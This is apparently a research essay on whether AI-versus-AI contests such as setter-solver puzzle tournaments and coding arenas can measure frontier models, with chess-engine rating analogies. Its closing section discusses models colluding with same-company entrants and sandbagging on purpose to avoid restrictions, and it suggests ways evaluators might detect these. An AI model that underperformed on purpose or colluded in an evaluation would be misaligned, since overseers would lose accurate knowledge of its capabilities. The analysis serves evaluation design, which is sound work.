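A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models get up to 30 steps to revise their programs, which then play each other. The models receive detailed logs of the results before the next round, but they keep no memory between rounds except what they wrote in their own files. A model that submits an invalid program loses the round. Each of the 28 pairs played ten tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

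The table shows the overall Elo ratings and those from two of the arenas.

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | 1,641 | 1,248 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | 1,199 | 1,599 |
| o3 | 1,343 | 1,348 | 1,277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,223 | 1,339 | 1,233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,200 | 926 | 1,429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,125 | 1,043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1,004 | 1,170 | 886 |
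| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

The harness probably affects these results less than it affects chess results. Between 10% and 16% of the models' commands failed, depending on the model, but the command after a failure worked more than 80% of the time. In a separate test against human-written programs, Yang and colleagues gave three models a harness with more tools, and no model's rank changed by more than two places.

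The models' main weakness was learning from their results. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the models' work, and checked its judgements against their own on 100 examples. Every model except the two Claude Sonnets made changes that neither the logs nor its own tests supported in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, and o3 in only about 20%.

Yet o3 finished third, just behind two models that tested their work far more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the winner, created more than 30 files per tournament and did not use 18 of them after the round in which it made them. Winning a tournament therefore shows that a model can produce an effective program, but it is weak evidence that the model works carefully or writes code that others could maintain.

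Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a failure to adapt, but part of the drop occurs because models lose most often to strong opponents and face the same opponent in the next round.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether models can study an opponent by letting three models read each other's Core War programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at its opponent's code in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell slightly. GPT-5 looked in only 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points.

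### Comparison with human-written programs

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program by an expert human programmer. Yang and colleagues then had models climb ladders of human-written programs, ordered by strength. A model moved up if it won most of seven rounds against a program, including the last round. The RobotRumble ladder had 58 programs and the Core War ladder had 264, and no model reached the top of either.

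How far the models got is less clear. The strongest opponent GPT-5 mini beat ranked 57th of 58 in RobotRumble and 260th of 264 in Core War. Yang and colleagues call these the best results, which would put GPT-5 mini within a few places of the top. But they conclude that a large gap remains between models and human experts, and in the main Core War contest GPT-5 mini was the weakest of the four models tested on the ladder.

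The figures make more sense if first place is the strongest program. On that reading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in RobotRumble, where it beat the program ranked 43rd of 58 and so passed the weakest 16. GPT-5 did best in Core War, where it beat the program ranked 201st of 264 and so passed the weakest 64. These were 2025 models, and later ones may have ranked much higher.

### Does skill at a game carry over?

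Supporters of game-based tests make broad claims for them. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, argues that games require models to plan, adapt and respond to an intelligent opponent, and so provide "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". Kelly argues that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation skills that AI assistants need to work with people. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think the skills apply directly to financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response.

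Playing chess well doesn't require general abilities, since Stockfish plays far better than any person and can't do anything else. Google concedes that such engines would beat every frontier language model, but argues that language models aren't built for any particular game. If a model that learned to write, program and reason also plays chess well, it may be using general abilities that Stockfish doesn't have.

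This answer is reasonable as long as nobody has trained the model specifically for the game. But millions of chess games are available online, and Khan and colleagues think the models' familiarity with popular games almost certainly comes from their training data. A developer could also train a model on chess to raise its rating. The rating would then be weaker evidence of general ability, and outsiders might not know why it had risen. New games would give better evidence until developers began to train on them.

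If each game measured general problem-solving ability, the same models should do well in all of them. In Game Arena, the rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16 for the ten models that played both. Among the eight models that played all three games, Werewolf rankings have a correlation of 0.62 with chess and 0.21 with poker. With so few models, all three correlations could be due to chance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the games test different kinds of strategic skill. This conclusion supports using several games, but it also means that success at one is weak evidence of general ability.

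Skill may not even carry over between two ways of playing the same game. When models wrote poker programs in CodeClash, GPT-5 mini came second out of eight, ahead of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the same three models played poker directly in Game Arena, GPT-5 mini was last by a wide margin, while the other two made a profit. The contests differed in their other opponents and details, but GPT-5 mini may be better at programming a strategy than at applying one as it plays.

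Skill at chess also seems to be a poor predictor of skill at mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the four strongest solvers in Marro and colleagues' contest, but in chess it finished 289 points below GPT-5 mini.

Model rankings are more consistent across CodeClash's arenas, with an average rank correlation of about 0.61 over the 15 possible pairs. This would be expected if the contests share a common skill, since every arena requires a model to write and improve a program. CodeClash is therefore a more plausible guide to other programming work than chess is to running a supply chain, because the tasks are more similar.

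A direct test would check whether game ratings predict how well models do at some other job better than ordinary benchmark scores do. The checks in these programmes are weaker. Khan and colleagues confirmed that Llama models finished in the expected order, and Alyahya and colleagues found that larger Llama models generally did better at chess and debate. But larger models tend to do better at most things, so a game could pass this check without measuring planning or any other particular skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare their games only with one another.

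## Do contests between AI systems really have no ceiling?

A contest that measured the right ability would still be of little use if it saturated as quickly as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. Designers of both kinds of contest say theirs won't. Henniger and Poesia say tests like theirs "cannot be saturated by design", and Kelly says that in games "difficulty scales with the level of competition".

The argument that these contests have no ceiling starts from the rating scale. Ratings have no maximum, unlike percentage scores, which stop at 100. If the leader has 1,900 points and a new system beats it ten times as often as it loses, the new system gets 2,300. Another system with the same record against that one could get 2,700. In a setter-solver test, a stronger system can also write harder tasks, so the test should get harder whenever one joins.

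This shows that the scale always has room for a better system, but not that the contest can measure how good that system is. An evaluator can place a system on the scale only if some opponent occasionally beats it. Suppose a newcomer wins all 100 of its matches against the old leader. No finite rating fits that result best, and the evaluator can say only, with 95% confidence, that the newcomer is at least 600 points ahead. Xu and colleagues have the same difficulty with problems that every solver or no solver gets right, so they add a small penalty to their formula to keep those ratings finite.

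### What happened when stronger models joined

MathDuels provides some evidence that new models make a contest harder. Xu and colleagues treated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as newcomers and picked the three most accurate of the other solvers, which were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5. At least one of these three failed on 27.6% of the newcomers' problems, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other 17 models.

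The paper puts the number of newcomers' problems at 275, which can't be right, because each model set only 30. The two newcomers together had between 49 and 60 valid problems, since the verifier dropped only 11 in the whole contest. The only number in that range that gives 27.6% is 58, with 16 successes. The other models would then have had 501 valid problems, and 40 out of 501 is 8.0%. The finding therefore probably rests on 16 successful problems. With so few, the newcomers' true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 40%, which is still well above 8%.

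The comparison also makes new models in general look stronger than they are, because Xu and colleagues chose the two strongest. MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5.4 mini are newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the release dates in the paper's reference list, but their setter ratings are 1,122 and 1,218, compared with Gemini's 1,624. A new model makes the contest harder only if it is good at setting problems. Even GPT-5.4's setter rating was only 46 points higher than GPT-5.2's.

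The Token Games allows a rough comparison over time. In the first tournament, published by Henniger and Poesia in February 2026, ten models set 900 puzzles, and opponents failed on 20.5% of the valid ones. In the October version, with mostly newer models, opponents failed on 22.6%. Without GPT-4o, a much older model that failed on most of its puzzles, the October rate was 19%. The best setter won 43% of its rounds in February and 60% in October. The puzzles therefore seem to have stayed about as hard for the solvers over one generation of models, whereas a fixed set would have become easier.

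### How much of the contest still separates the models

A contest's difficulty can keep pace with the solvers on average even if many of its problems are of little use. In MathDuels, 39% of the valid problems were solved by every solver, so they provide almost no information about which solver is better.

Such problems may have some use if an evaluator looks at the solutions as well as the scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. The researchers collected only the correct solutions to these tasks from 16 newer models, had a language model compare the solutions in pairs, and used the results to predict how well each newer model would do on harder tasks. The squared error was 5.3 times lower than when they predicted the older models' average for every newer model.

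The method is less reliable when a new kind of model appears. When it was calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. It also needs existing results for the older models on a set of harder tasks. In three of the four fields tested, hiding the models' reasoning made its errors three to four times as large. An evaluator could use the method to get more information from a contest that is starting to saturate, but would still need hard tasks.

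In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score 98.9% and 97.6% as solvers, close to the ceiling, so only setting still separates them, and setting separates close rivals less well than the overall figures suggest. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each set 42 puzzles for the other. GPT-5.5 failed on only 12 valid puzzles in the entire tournament, so GPT-5.4 can't have beaten it in more than 12 of those 42 rounds, or 29%. Against everyone else, GPT-5.4 won at least 62% of its rounds. GPT-5.4 failed on only five puzzles in all, so GPT-5.5 can't have won more than five of its 42 rounds against it. In a tournament between strong models only, most rounds would be draws.

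### Why should an equal opponent fail?

Suppose GPT-5.4 plays against a copy of itself. To score as a setter, it has to produce a task that it can solve but its copy can't. The copy has the same abilities, so it should be able to solve the task too. On this argument, the feasibility gate that keeps a contest fair also prevents equally capable systems from ever beating each other.

Two copies of the same system should tie, but evaluators mostly want to compare systems that are nearly equal. If equal systems can't beat each other, nearly equal ones will rarely do so either.

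Henniger and Poesia ran a similar experiment, in which each model tried to solve its own valid puzzles without its notes. Each time a model failed, it had in effect set a puzzle that would have beaten a copy of itself. The table compares these failures with the rounds the same setters won in the tournament.

| Setter | Rounds won against the other entrants | Rounds it would have won against itself |
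|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.9% | 10.4% |

The four strong setters would win far fewer rounds against themselves, as the argument implies, but they would still win some. DeepSeek V3.2 would even beat itself more often than it beat its opponents.

A setter can start with the answer and build the task around it. In one round, GPT-5.4 wrote a six-line puzzle whose intended answer was the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, a divisor of a large number. Grok 4.20 failed to solve it. Multiplying two large numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard.

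Without notes, GPT-5.4 again solved 332 of the 431 puzzles with which it had beaten its opponents, and failed on 99. So at most about 23% of its wins depended on knowing how it had built the puzzle, and perhaps fewer, since it may have failed some by bad luck. For Claude Opus 4.8, this upper limit is 36%.

Winning this way is evidence of ability if the setter needed insight to hide the solution, but poor evidence if the setter only multiplied two primes and kept them secret. In MathQuiz, Khan and colleagues required the setter to solve its own task without the secret. That requirement would exclude such puzzles, but it would also make draws between equally able systems more common.

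Extra thinking time is another possible advantage. In MathDuels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,919 points with more reasoning, which put it first, and 1,503 with less, which put it 11th. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 233 points. Each model was the same at both settings, so a setter allowed to think for longer than its opponent can win without knowing more.

This may explain part of GPT-5.4's lead in The Token Games, where it produced 26.1 million output tokens to GPT-5.5's 10.8 million. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote slightly more than GPT-5.4 and won far fewer rounds as a setter, so length alone doesn't make good puzzles. Making better use of the same budget is an ability, but when contestants' budgets differ, the result partly reflects that difference, so an evaluator should report the budgets along with the ratings.

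Chance also lets a system beat its equal. Suppose two equal systems have the same probability of solving any given task, and that this probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks they think of. If the setter keeps a task after solving it once, the other system will fail on a third of the tasks kept. If the setter has to solve each task three times in a row, the other system will fail on a fifth. Requiring more solves makes the tasks fairer, but fewer rounds are decisive.

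This kind of luck favours neither side, so it averages out over many duels, but it can decide a single one. If two copies of a model each win 20% of their rounds as setter, a 14-round duel has a winner 73% of the time. Henniger and Poesia repeated each pairing three times with the same model going first. All three duels had the same outcome in 61% of cases, and each model won at least once in 18%. A single win is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. However, solving the same kind of task consistently is also an ability, and repeated duels do measure it.

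Finally, two systems with equal overall ability may know different things. GPT-5.5 set 27 puzzles that Henniger and Poesia labelled as elliptic-curve cryptography, and no other model set any. Gemini 3.1 Pro was likewise the only model to set puzzles labelled as lambda calculus, a formal theory of functions, and it set 11. A win on such a puzzle reflects real knowledge of the subject but, as with Fior's cubics, is little evidence of general ability.

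Rare facts are a less reliable advantage, because the opponent may know them too. GPT-5.5 once disguised the first block of the Bitcoin ledger as a puzzle. Solving it by guessing would have taken up to four billion tries, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the answer. In another round, GPT-5.5 tried to write out a 64-digit constant from memory, got one digit wrong and lost the point.

### Chess far above human level

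Chess is the longest-running test of whether contests can keep measuring players that no person can beat. Volunteers run chess programs, called engines, against each other thousands of times and publish the engines' ratings. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) included Leela Chess Zero, the first program to pass 3,600 points on that list.

The ratings have continued to show progress, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to understand the moves. The Stockfish project estimated that version 14 of its engine was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top engine in 2016. That is a gain of about 80 points a year. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, winning over three times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

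But testers had to change the contest to keep it informative. Engines this strong draw most of their games from ordinary openings, and draws limit how far apart two ratings can be. If a fraction d of the games are draws, the better engine can score at most 1 − d/2, even if it never loses. With 90% draws, that is 55%, or a rating lead of 35 points.

*Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, by the tester Stefan Pohl, describes sets of chess openings that give White a clear advantage. Engines play in pairs of games, swapping colours so that each gets the better side once. When Stockfish's developers adopted one of these sets to test changes to their program, Pohl expected draws to fall from around 90% to around 50% (*New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*).

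In a test reported in *UHO 2022 Openings released*, about 90% of games with traditional openings were draws, and the measured lead was 26 rating points. With one of the unbalanced sets, 57.5% were draws and the lead was 91 points. Part of this increase doesn't make the difference easier to detect, because decisive games also make the results noisier. If the 1,000 games are treated as independent, the lead rises from about 7.6 to 13.5 standard errors. Testers would then need about a third as many games to detect the same difference, a smaller gain than the ratings suggest.

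The size of a rating gap therefore depends on the rules testers choose. One suggestion in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* is to ignore draws, which would turn the 91-point lead from the same 1,000 games into a 241-point lead. Larry Kaufman, a chess programmer, warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others don't, rating differences will mostly depend on how many games come from each group.

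Unbalanced openings also have a limit. An engine that wins every game with the better side and draws every game with the worse one scores 75%, a lead of about 191 rating points. *Testing depend largely on good Openings*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, gives nearly the same figure but puts "no obvious limit" on ratings as long as testers pair engines that are close in strength. Ratings could then reach 5,000 or 6,000 through a series of engines, each slightly stronger than the last.

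That works only while new engines can still beat the old ones. If White's advantage is too large, both engines win with White and every pair ends 1–1. In *UHO Draw Death?*, Kappe saw signs of this among the ten or so best engines, with some games effectively over two or three moves after the opening. Testers have to find openings near the border between a draw and a win, and as engines improve, fewer positions will be close enough to separate the engines.

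The current lists also show how hard it is to rank the top engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives ratings for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Reckless leads with 4,101 points (±8) and Stockfish 18 has 4,093 (±9), after about 6,000 games each. The next list, for another shuffled form of chess, reverses their order. The top ten engines on each list are within about 60 points of each other.

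### An absolute standard for part of the game

For positions with few pieces, chess also has a standard that doesn't depend on the other contestants. Programmers have built endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. Programmers build these tables by starting from all the checkmates and working backward, marking which earlier positions lead to a forced win.

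With a tablebase, an evaluator can count how often an engine turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. This measure doesn't depend on which other engines are tested, so results can be compared from year to year. It also has a clear ceiling, since an engine that makes no such mistakes can't improve its results in those endings against a perfect opponent.

Nobody has a tablebase for the full game of chess, so ratings can't show how far the best engines are from perfect play. A long run of draws might mean that both engines are nearly perfect, or that neither can find the other's mistakes. Setter-solver tests have nothing like a tablebase for open-ended mathematics or programming, although an evaluator could include some tasks in which a computer has worked out every case.

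### The ceilings that remain

In a finite game such as chess, perfect play is the upper limit, and draws make the contest uninformative well before anyone reaches it. Mathematics has no hardest problem, so setter-solver tests in mathematics don't have to have a ceiling, but in practice the setters' abilities limit how hard the tests can get.

In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 set a third of the 2,090 valid puzzles that opponents failed to solve. GPT-5.4 was the strongest solver, but it never had to solve its own puzzles, so the hardest puzzles in the tournament did not test it. A model that is best at both setting and solving will have this advantage until a rival learns to write equally good puzzles.

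Designers can ask setters for harder tasks, much as chess testers impose unbalanced openings. The last stage of problem writing in MathDuels does this, and it produces harder problems than a setter would have written at first. But the setter still has to be able to make the problem harder while keeping it valid.

When no program can check the answers, a contest is also limited by the ability of the model or person judging it. Once tasks are too hard for that judge to assess, making them harder no longer helps, and the contest may keep producing wins and losses that don't reflect ability.

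Cost is a softer limit, because it rises steeply as systems become harder to separate. Suppose one strong model wins 6% of its rounds as a setter and another wins 4%. An evaluator would need about 900 puzzles from each, or 130 duels, for that gap to reach the usual 95% significance level. At the prices Henniger and Poesia paid for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, that would cost just under $1,000. A gap a quarter as large would take about 16 times as many duels and cost around $15,000.

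These sums are small for an AI company. MathDuels could also afford more problems. Its 30 problems per model leave many places in the ranking undecided. Claude Opus 4.6 finished fourth, but its true place could be anywhere from third to eighth. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from 153 with 18 entrants to 4,950 with 100. Henniger and Poesia point out that a rating model can work with only some of the pairings, so a new model needn't play every old one. Where a contest needs human adjudicators, the limited number of experts is a tighter constraint than money.

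## How can a contestant win without being more able?

In SepaRank, setters could gain by committing to false answers. A checked sample solution prevents this, but a setter can still build a task around a true answer that nobody else can find. Without breaking the usual rules, a contestant can also gain from a bigger computing budget, a favourable prompt or practice at the game itself.

### Tasks with a secret

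The standard trapdoor task is factoring. A setter multiplies two large primes and asks the solver to find them from the product, which is far harder than multiplying them.

The RSA challenge numbers, which cryptographers published to see how hard factoring is, show the size of the gap. The largest publicly factored by September 2026 is RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits (896 bits). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it on idle graphics processors (GPUs) with Claude's help, the second record in 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The researcher, Stephen Weis, published both factors on his page *RSA-896* (2026), and anyone can check them with one multiplication.

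Faster factoring doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, because a setter can choose a longer number with almost no extra effort. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents made attacks on 1,024-bit numbers cheaper in November 2026, but that numbers of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

In The Token Games, a setter could pose this task in one line by asking for a whole number between 1 and N that divides N. The setter's sample solution would pass the game's check, and a setter with a computer could win all seven of its rounds this way. If every contestant did this, every duel would end 7–7 and the tournament would produce no ranking.

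The published tournament had some protection because setters had to do the arithmetic without running code. DeepSeek V3.2 tried to set a small puzzle based on RSA encryption, using the number 1,022,117, and got its own sample solution wrong. That number is 1,009 × 1,013, so an opponent could have factored it by trial and error.

Hash functions offer another trapdoor because they turn a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A model without tools can't realistically compute a standard hash, but it can use one that has already been published. GPT-5.5 built a puzzle around a published test case that gives a 24-letter password and its hash. It disguised the letters with a simple cipher and encoded them in the exponents of the first 24 primes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the test case and gave the correct answer, a number more than 3,000 digits long.

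### How many wins depended on a secret?

Henniger and Poesia had a language model label the tournament's puzzles by topic, with an average of 5.58 labels per puzzle. The two highest-rated entrants often used topics that are well suited to trapdoors. Cryptography appeared in 50.7% of GPT-5.5's puzzles and hashing in 48.3% of GPT-5.4's.

These topics also had some of the lowest solve rates. The three models that attempted the puzzles outside the duels solved 45% of those labelled cryptography and 36% of those labelled HMAC, a hash that uses a secret key. They solved 72% of all valid puzzles and 94% of those about manipulating digits.

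The low rates may depend more on who wrote the puzzles than on their topics. The same three models solved only 34% of GPT-5.5's valid puzzles across all topics and 23% of GPT-5.4's, both lower than the 45% for cryptography. The topic labels are also broad enough that DeepSeek's easily factored number counts as cryptography. Comparing cryptographic puzzles with other puzzles by the same setter would show how much the topic matters.

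Henniger and Poesia argue that their 95.0% solve rate suggests the puzzles are hard but fair. This is the share of valid puzzles that either the opponent solved during the duel or the setter solved when it tried again without its notes. However, opponents solved most of these puzzles, and a setter can't have used a trapdoor to win a point on a puzzle its opponent solved.

The puzzles that matter are the 2,090 that beat the opponent. Setters later solved 1,611 of these without their notes, which leaves 479, or 23%, that nobody solved in either attempt. The share varies a lot between setters:

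| Setter | Puzzles that beat the opponent | Setter also failed without notes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 19 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 46 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 99 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 74 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 133 | 55 | 41% |

GPT-5.5's most common topic was cryptography, but it could re-solve nearly all of the puzzles it won with. This is fairly good evidence that it wasn't winning mainly through trapdoors.

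One weakness of this test is that language models tend to repeat themselves when they choose something "at random", so a setter may find its old secret by picking the same one again. An opponent that tends to make different choices wouldn't have that advantage. A better test would give the 2,090 puzzles to strong models from other companies, with several attempts each. The 23% could also be too high, because a setter that failed once might have succeeded on a second try.

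So secrets probably decided a minority of the wins, but the result might not hold once setters can run code. Evaluators have at least three remedies:

- They can make the setter solve its task without the secret, as ZeroSumEval does, at the price of more draws between equals.
- They can reward the setter only if some third contestant solves the task. This also denies credit to a setter whose fair task is beyond everyone else, which is exactly the setter an evaluator would most like to find.
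- They can rank contestants only on their answers. Gould and colleagues point out that a task on which every model does equally badly has no effect on such a ranking. But this throws away the evidence about setting, which separated the best models in The Token Games.

### Questions that suit their author

A setter that uses no secret can still choose topics that it happens to be good at. Gould and colleagues looked for this in SKATE's main game, where six models could set at most 300 questions between them over 50 rounds. The pattern became clear only after they dropped the questions that the setter itself got right 55% of the time or less.

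That filter alone can create the pattern. Suppose all the models are equally able, and each one's success rate on a question is independent of the others' and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Keeping only the questions on which the setter scores above 55% gives it an average of 77.5%, while its rivals' average stays at 50%. The setter appears to have a 27.5-point advantage on its own questions, even though it did nothing to favour itself. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so the distortion would be smaller.

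As a control, an evaluator could filter GPT-4o's questions by Gemini's success instead of GPT-4o's, then measure Gemini's lead over the other models. If GPT-4o favours itself, its lead after filtering by its own success should be larger than Gemini's lead after filtering by Gemini's.

The Token Games has a related result from a larger sample. Models from one company share training methods and perhaps data, so they might find each other's puzzles easier. Henniger and Poesia tested this with a statistical model that accounted for the strength of each setter and solver. The odds of solving a puzzle were 1.03 times as high when its setter and solver came from the same company, a difference of about half a percentage point. Randomly shuffling the company labels gave a p-value of 0.87, so the difference is well within what chance would produce.

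This doesn't contradict Gould and colleagues, because a model may favour itself without favouring related models. In The Token Games, a setter scores nothing just for giving a correct sample solution, so writing puzzles that suit its own strengths helps only if the opponent fails to solve them. The contest is partly meant to reward this, since knowing something the opponent doesn't is a real ability. But the result becomes misleading when a setter wins repeatedly with the same narrow piece of knowledge.

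### Setting the same task again

The tournament's puzzles are less varied than their 3,607 topic labels suggest. Modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) appears on 49.0% of all puzzles, while 81% of the labels appear on five puzzles or fewer. Some setters were much narrower. Gemini 3 Flash used bit manipulation (operating directly on the ones and zeros of a number) in 80.7% of its puzzles.

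The prompt tells setters not to repeat earlier puzzles, but no rule enforces this. If an opponent is bad at bit manipulation, the setter can score several times from that one weakness. A rival developer could also read the published duels and train its model on the topics that setter uses most.

SKATE's rule against similar texts can miss repeated questions that are worded differently. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this false variety the "Diversity Illusion". To counter it in training, its method stores earlier questions, penalises repeats, and uses code to compare the skills that questions require instead of their wording. The paper acknowledges that this may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise.

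An evaluator can also assign the topics. Marro and colleagues asked each model for one question in each of 44 fields, so no setter could earn its whole score with a single trick. Assigning topics leaves setters less free to find unexpected weaknesses, but it is probably worth it for comparing general ability.

### Effort, tools and instructions

The Token Games shows how much a rating can depend on the reasoning budget. GPT-5.5 got 1,445 points with full reasoning and 739 with less. Under the rating formula, a 706-point gap means odds of about 58 to one in favor of full reasoning. With full reasoning, the model produced 7.7 times as many output tokens and cost $340 to run, compared with $51. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 235 points higher when it produced 2.4 times as many tokens.

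A buyer or a safety evaluator may want to know what a model can do with a large budget. Running each model at several budgets and plotting its rating against cost would show both that and which differences between models remain at equal cost.

Tools can distort a contest even more. A model that could run code would solve SKATE's tasks immediately and could set large trapdoors in The Token Games. A ban on tools is hard to enforce when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator sees only the text it returns. Giving every contestant the same tools is easier to check.

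A setter's results also depend on its instructions. The prompt in The Token Games instructs the setter to make its puzzle "as hard as they can" and mentions a penalty for a wrong sample solution. It omits the size of that penalty and the fact that a solved puzzle carries no penalty for the setter. SKATE's prompt also calls for maximum difficulty, but only for questions that the setter can answer correctly at least 55% of the time. A model that follows instructions literally would take more risks under the first prompt. This may be one reason that 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's sample solutions in The Token Games were wrong.

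In MathDuels, more elaborate prompts made solvers' error rate on the best setters' problems almost five times as high. Prompts can therefore matter as much as the differences between models that a contest is meant to measure. Evaluators should tell every contestant the exact scoring rule and repeat part of the contest with reworded prompts. If two models swap ranks when the wording changes, the contest hasn't shown which is better.

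### Training for the contest

A developer can also train a model to play these games, using published methods such as *Absolute Zero*. There, a single model learns both to set tasks and to solve them, while a computer runs the code to check each task and answer. Every task has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing. The task is the same as SKATE's game when the output is missing, and very close to The Token Games when the input is.

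Such practice can produce real ability. In *Absolute Zero*, a coding model with seven billion parameters trained only on code, with no tasks written by people, and its average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. A higher contest rating after this kind of training would at least partly reflect greater ability. To find out how much, an evaluator could check whether the model improved by a similar amount on tests that don't resemble the training.

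It is less clear what the setter learns. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* found that the setter in *Absolute Zero* wrote harder and harder questions, but that the model's outputs lost variety faster than when the researchers stopped training the setter. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that in R-Zero-style training, the variety of questions stops growing early, at about the time the solver's progress levels off.

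Harder questions may not be better. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* trained a setter to write mathematical statements for a solver to prove in Lean. Training started from 3,323 problems, and the setter earned the most reward for statements the solver could prove only occasionally. With no other check on quality, the setter's statements became long and convoluted, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B".

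A feasibility gate wouldn't have removed these statements. The setter was rewarded only for statements that the solver proved at least once, so the rewarded statements were provable, and Lean had checked the proofs. A setter trained this way could win contest rounds by making its tasks tedious.

The researchers fixed the problem with a second model, called the guide, which scored each statement for relevance and clarity. The share of "A or B" conclusions then stayed close to that of the original problems. But the researchers had based the guide's instructions on flaws they found by reading the setter's output during a long test run. People can do this only while they can still tell a convoluted problem from a deep one.

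*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, describes a drift in the other direction, in which setters without outside correction tend to favour clean, familiar tasks like those in their original training data and neglect rare but demanding ones. The two findings may be compatible, since a model under little pressure could fall back on what it has seen most often, while one rewarded for its solver's failures could learn to add complications.

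The gate seems to matter even more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tried seven combinations of rewards and gates on each of two tasks that involved predicting a program's output. When the researchers removed the gate that checks tasks by running them, training collapsed and didn't recover, whichever reward they used. Rewarding the setter according to the true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's reward ignored those answers.

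If these results carry over to larger models, trained setters will be strongest in programming and formal mathematics, where a gate can check their tasks during training. In subjects where nobody can check the tasks, training is more likely to produce a setter that writes broken questions, and a contest without a gate might reward the setter for them.

Developers can train a solver against the contest as well. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), a solver that practised with an unchanging setter soon learned what it could from that setter and then stopped improving. If an evaluator uses a fixed, public group of setters, a contestant could likewise learn to handle those particular setters, much as the attackers learned to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Regularly adding new setters, keeping some private, and asking developers to disclose any training on the contest's format would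 make this harder.

### Losing on purpose

A contestant may sometimes have a reason to lose or to help another contestant. The scoring rule determines how many points contestants can gain by cooperating. If models really pursued the points described in SKATE's prompt, they could all gain by setting one another easy questions. In a zero-sum duel, two contestants can't increase their combined score by cooperating.

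Colluding contestants can move points from one to another, which matters in a tournament with several entrants from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic each had five of the 18 entrants in The Token Games. If all 18 were equally strong and four entrants from one company lost all their duels to the fifth, the fifth would win 63 of its 102 duels instead of 51, and its rating would rise by nearly 80 points.

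Nothing suggests that models deliberately failed on puzzles from their own company. If they had, their success rate on those puzzles would have been lower than expected, but it was very slightly higher. However, shared training could make those puzzles easier and hide a small amount of deliberate failure. Evaluators can also hide the opponents' names, although a model might recognise another by its style. The simplest safeguard is to recalculate the ratings without duels between models from the same company and see whether the order changes.

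Gould and colleagues also mention "early sandbagging", where a model could play badly at first so that its opponents set easier tasks later. This wouldn't have helped in The Token Games. Opponents solved 84% of valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the last, so a solver that failed its first puzzle on purpose would lose 0.84 points on average. It would gain at most 0.6 points in return, even if all six of its later puzzles stayed as easy as the first.

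Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem when a low rating is the goal. A developer might want a low rating if a high one would oblige it to add safeguards, and a model might aim for one if it had learned that appearing too capable leads to restrictions. A zero-sum score doesn't discourage this, because the penalty is the lower rating that the model or its developer wanted, and opponents benefit from the points the model gives up.

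Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to detect in a setter. If a model writes valid but easy puzzles, an evaluator can't tell from the score whether it was unable to write harder ones or chose not to. A solver may reveal that it is holding back by failing easy tasks while solving hard ones, or by doing much better on similar tasks outside the contest. An evaluator with enough access could also briefly train the model to win. If its rating then rises far more than so little training could explain, it was probably holding back before.

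## How can such a test be validated when no person can check it?

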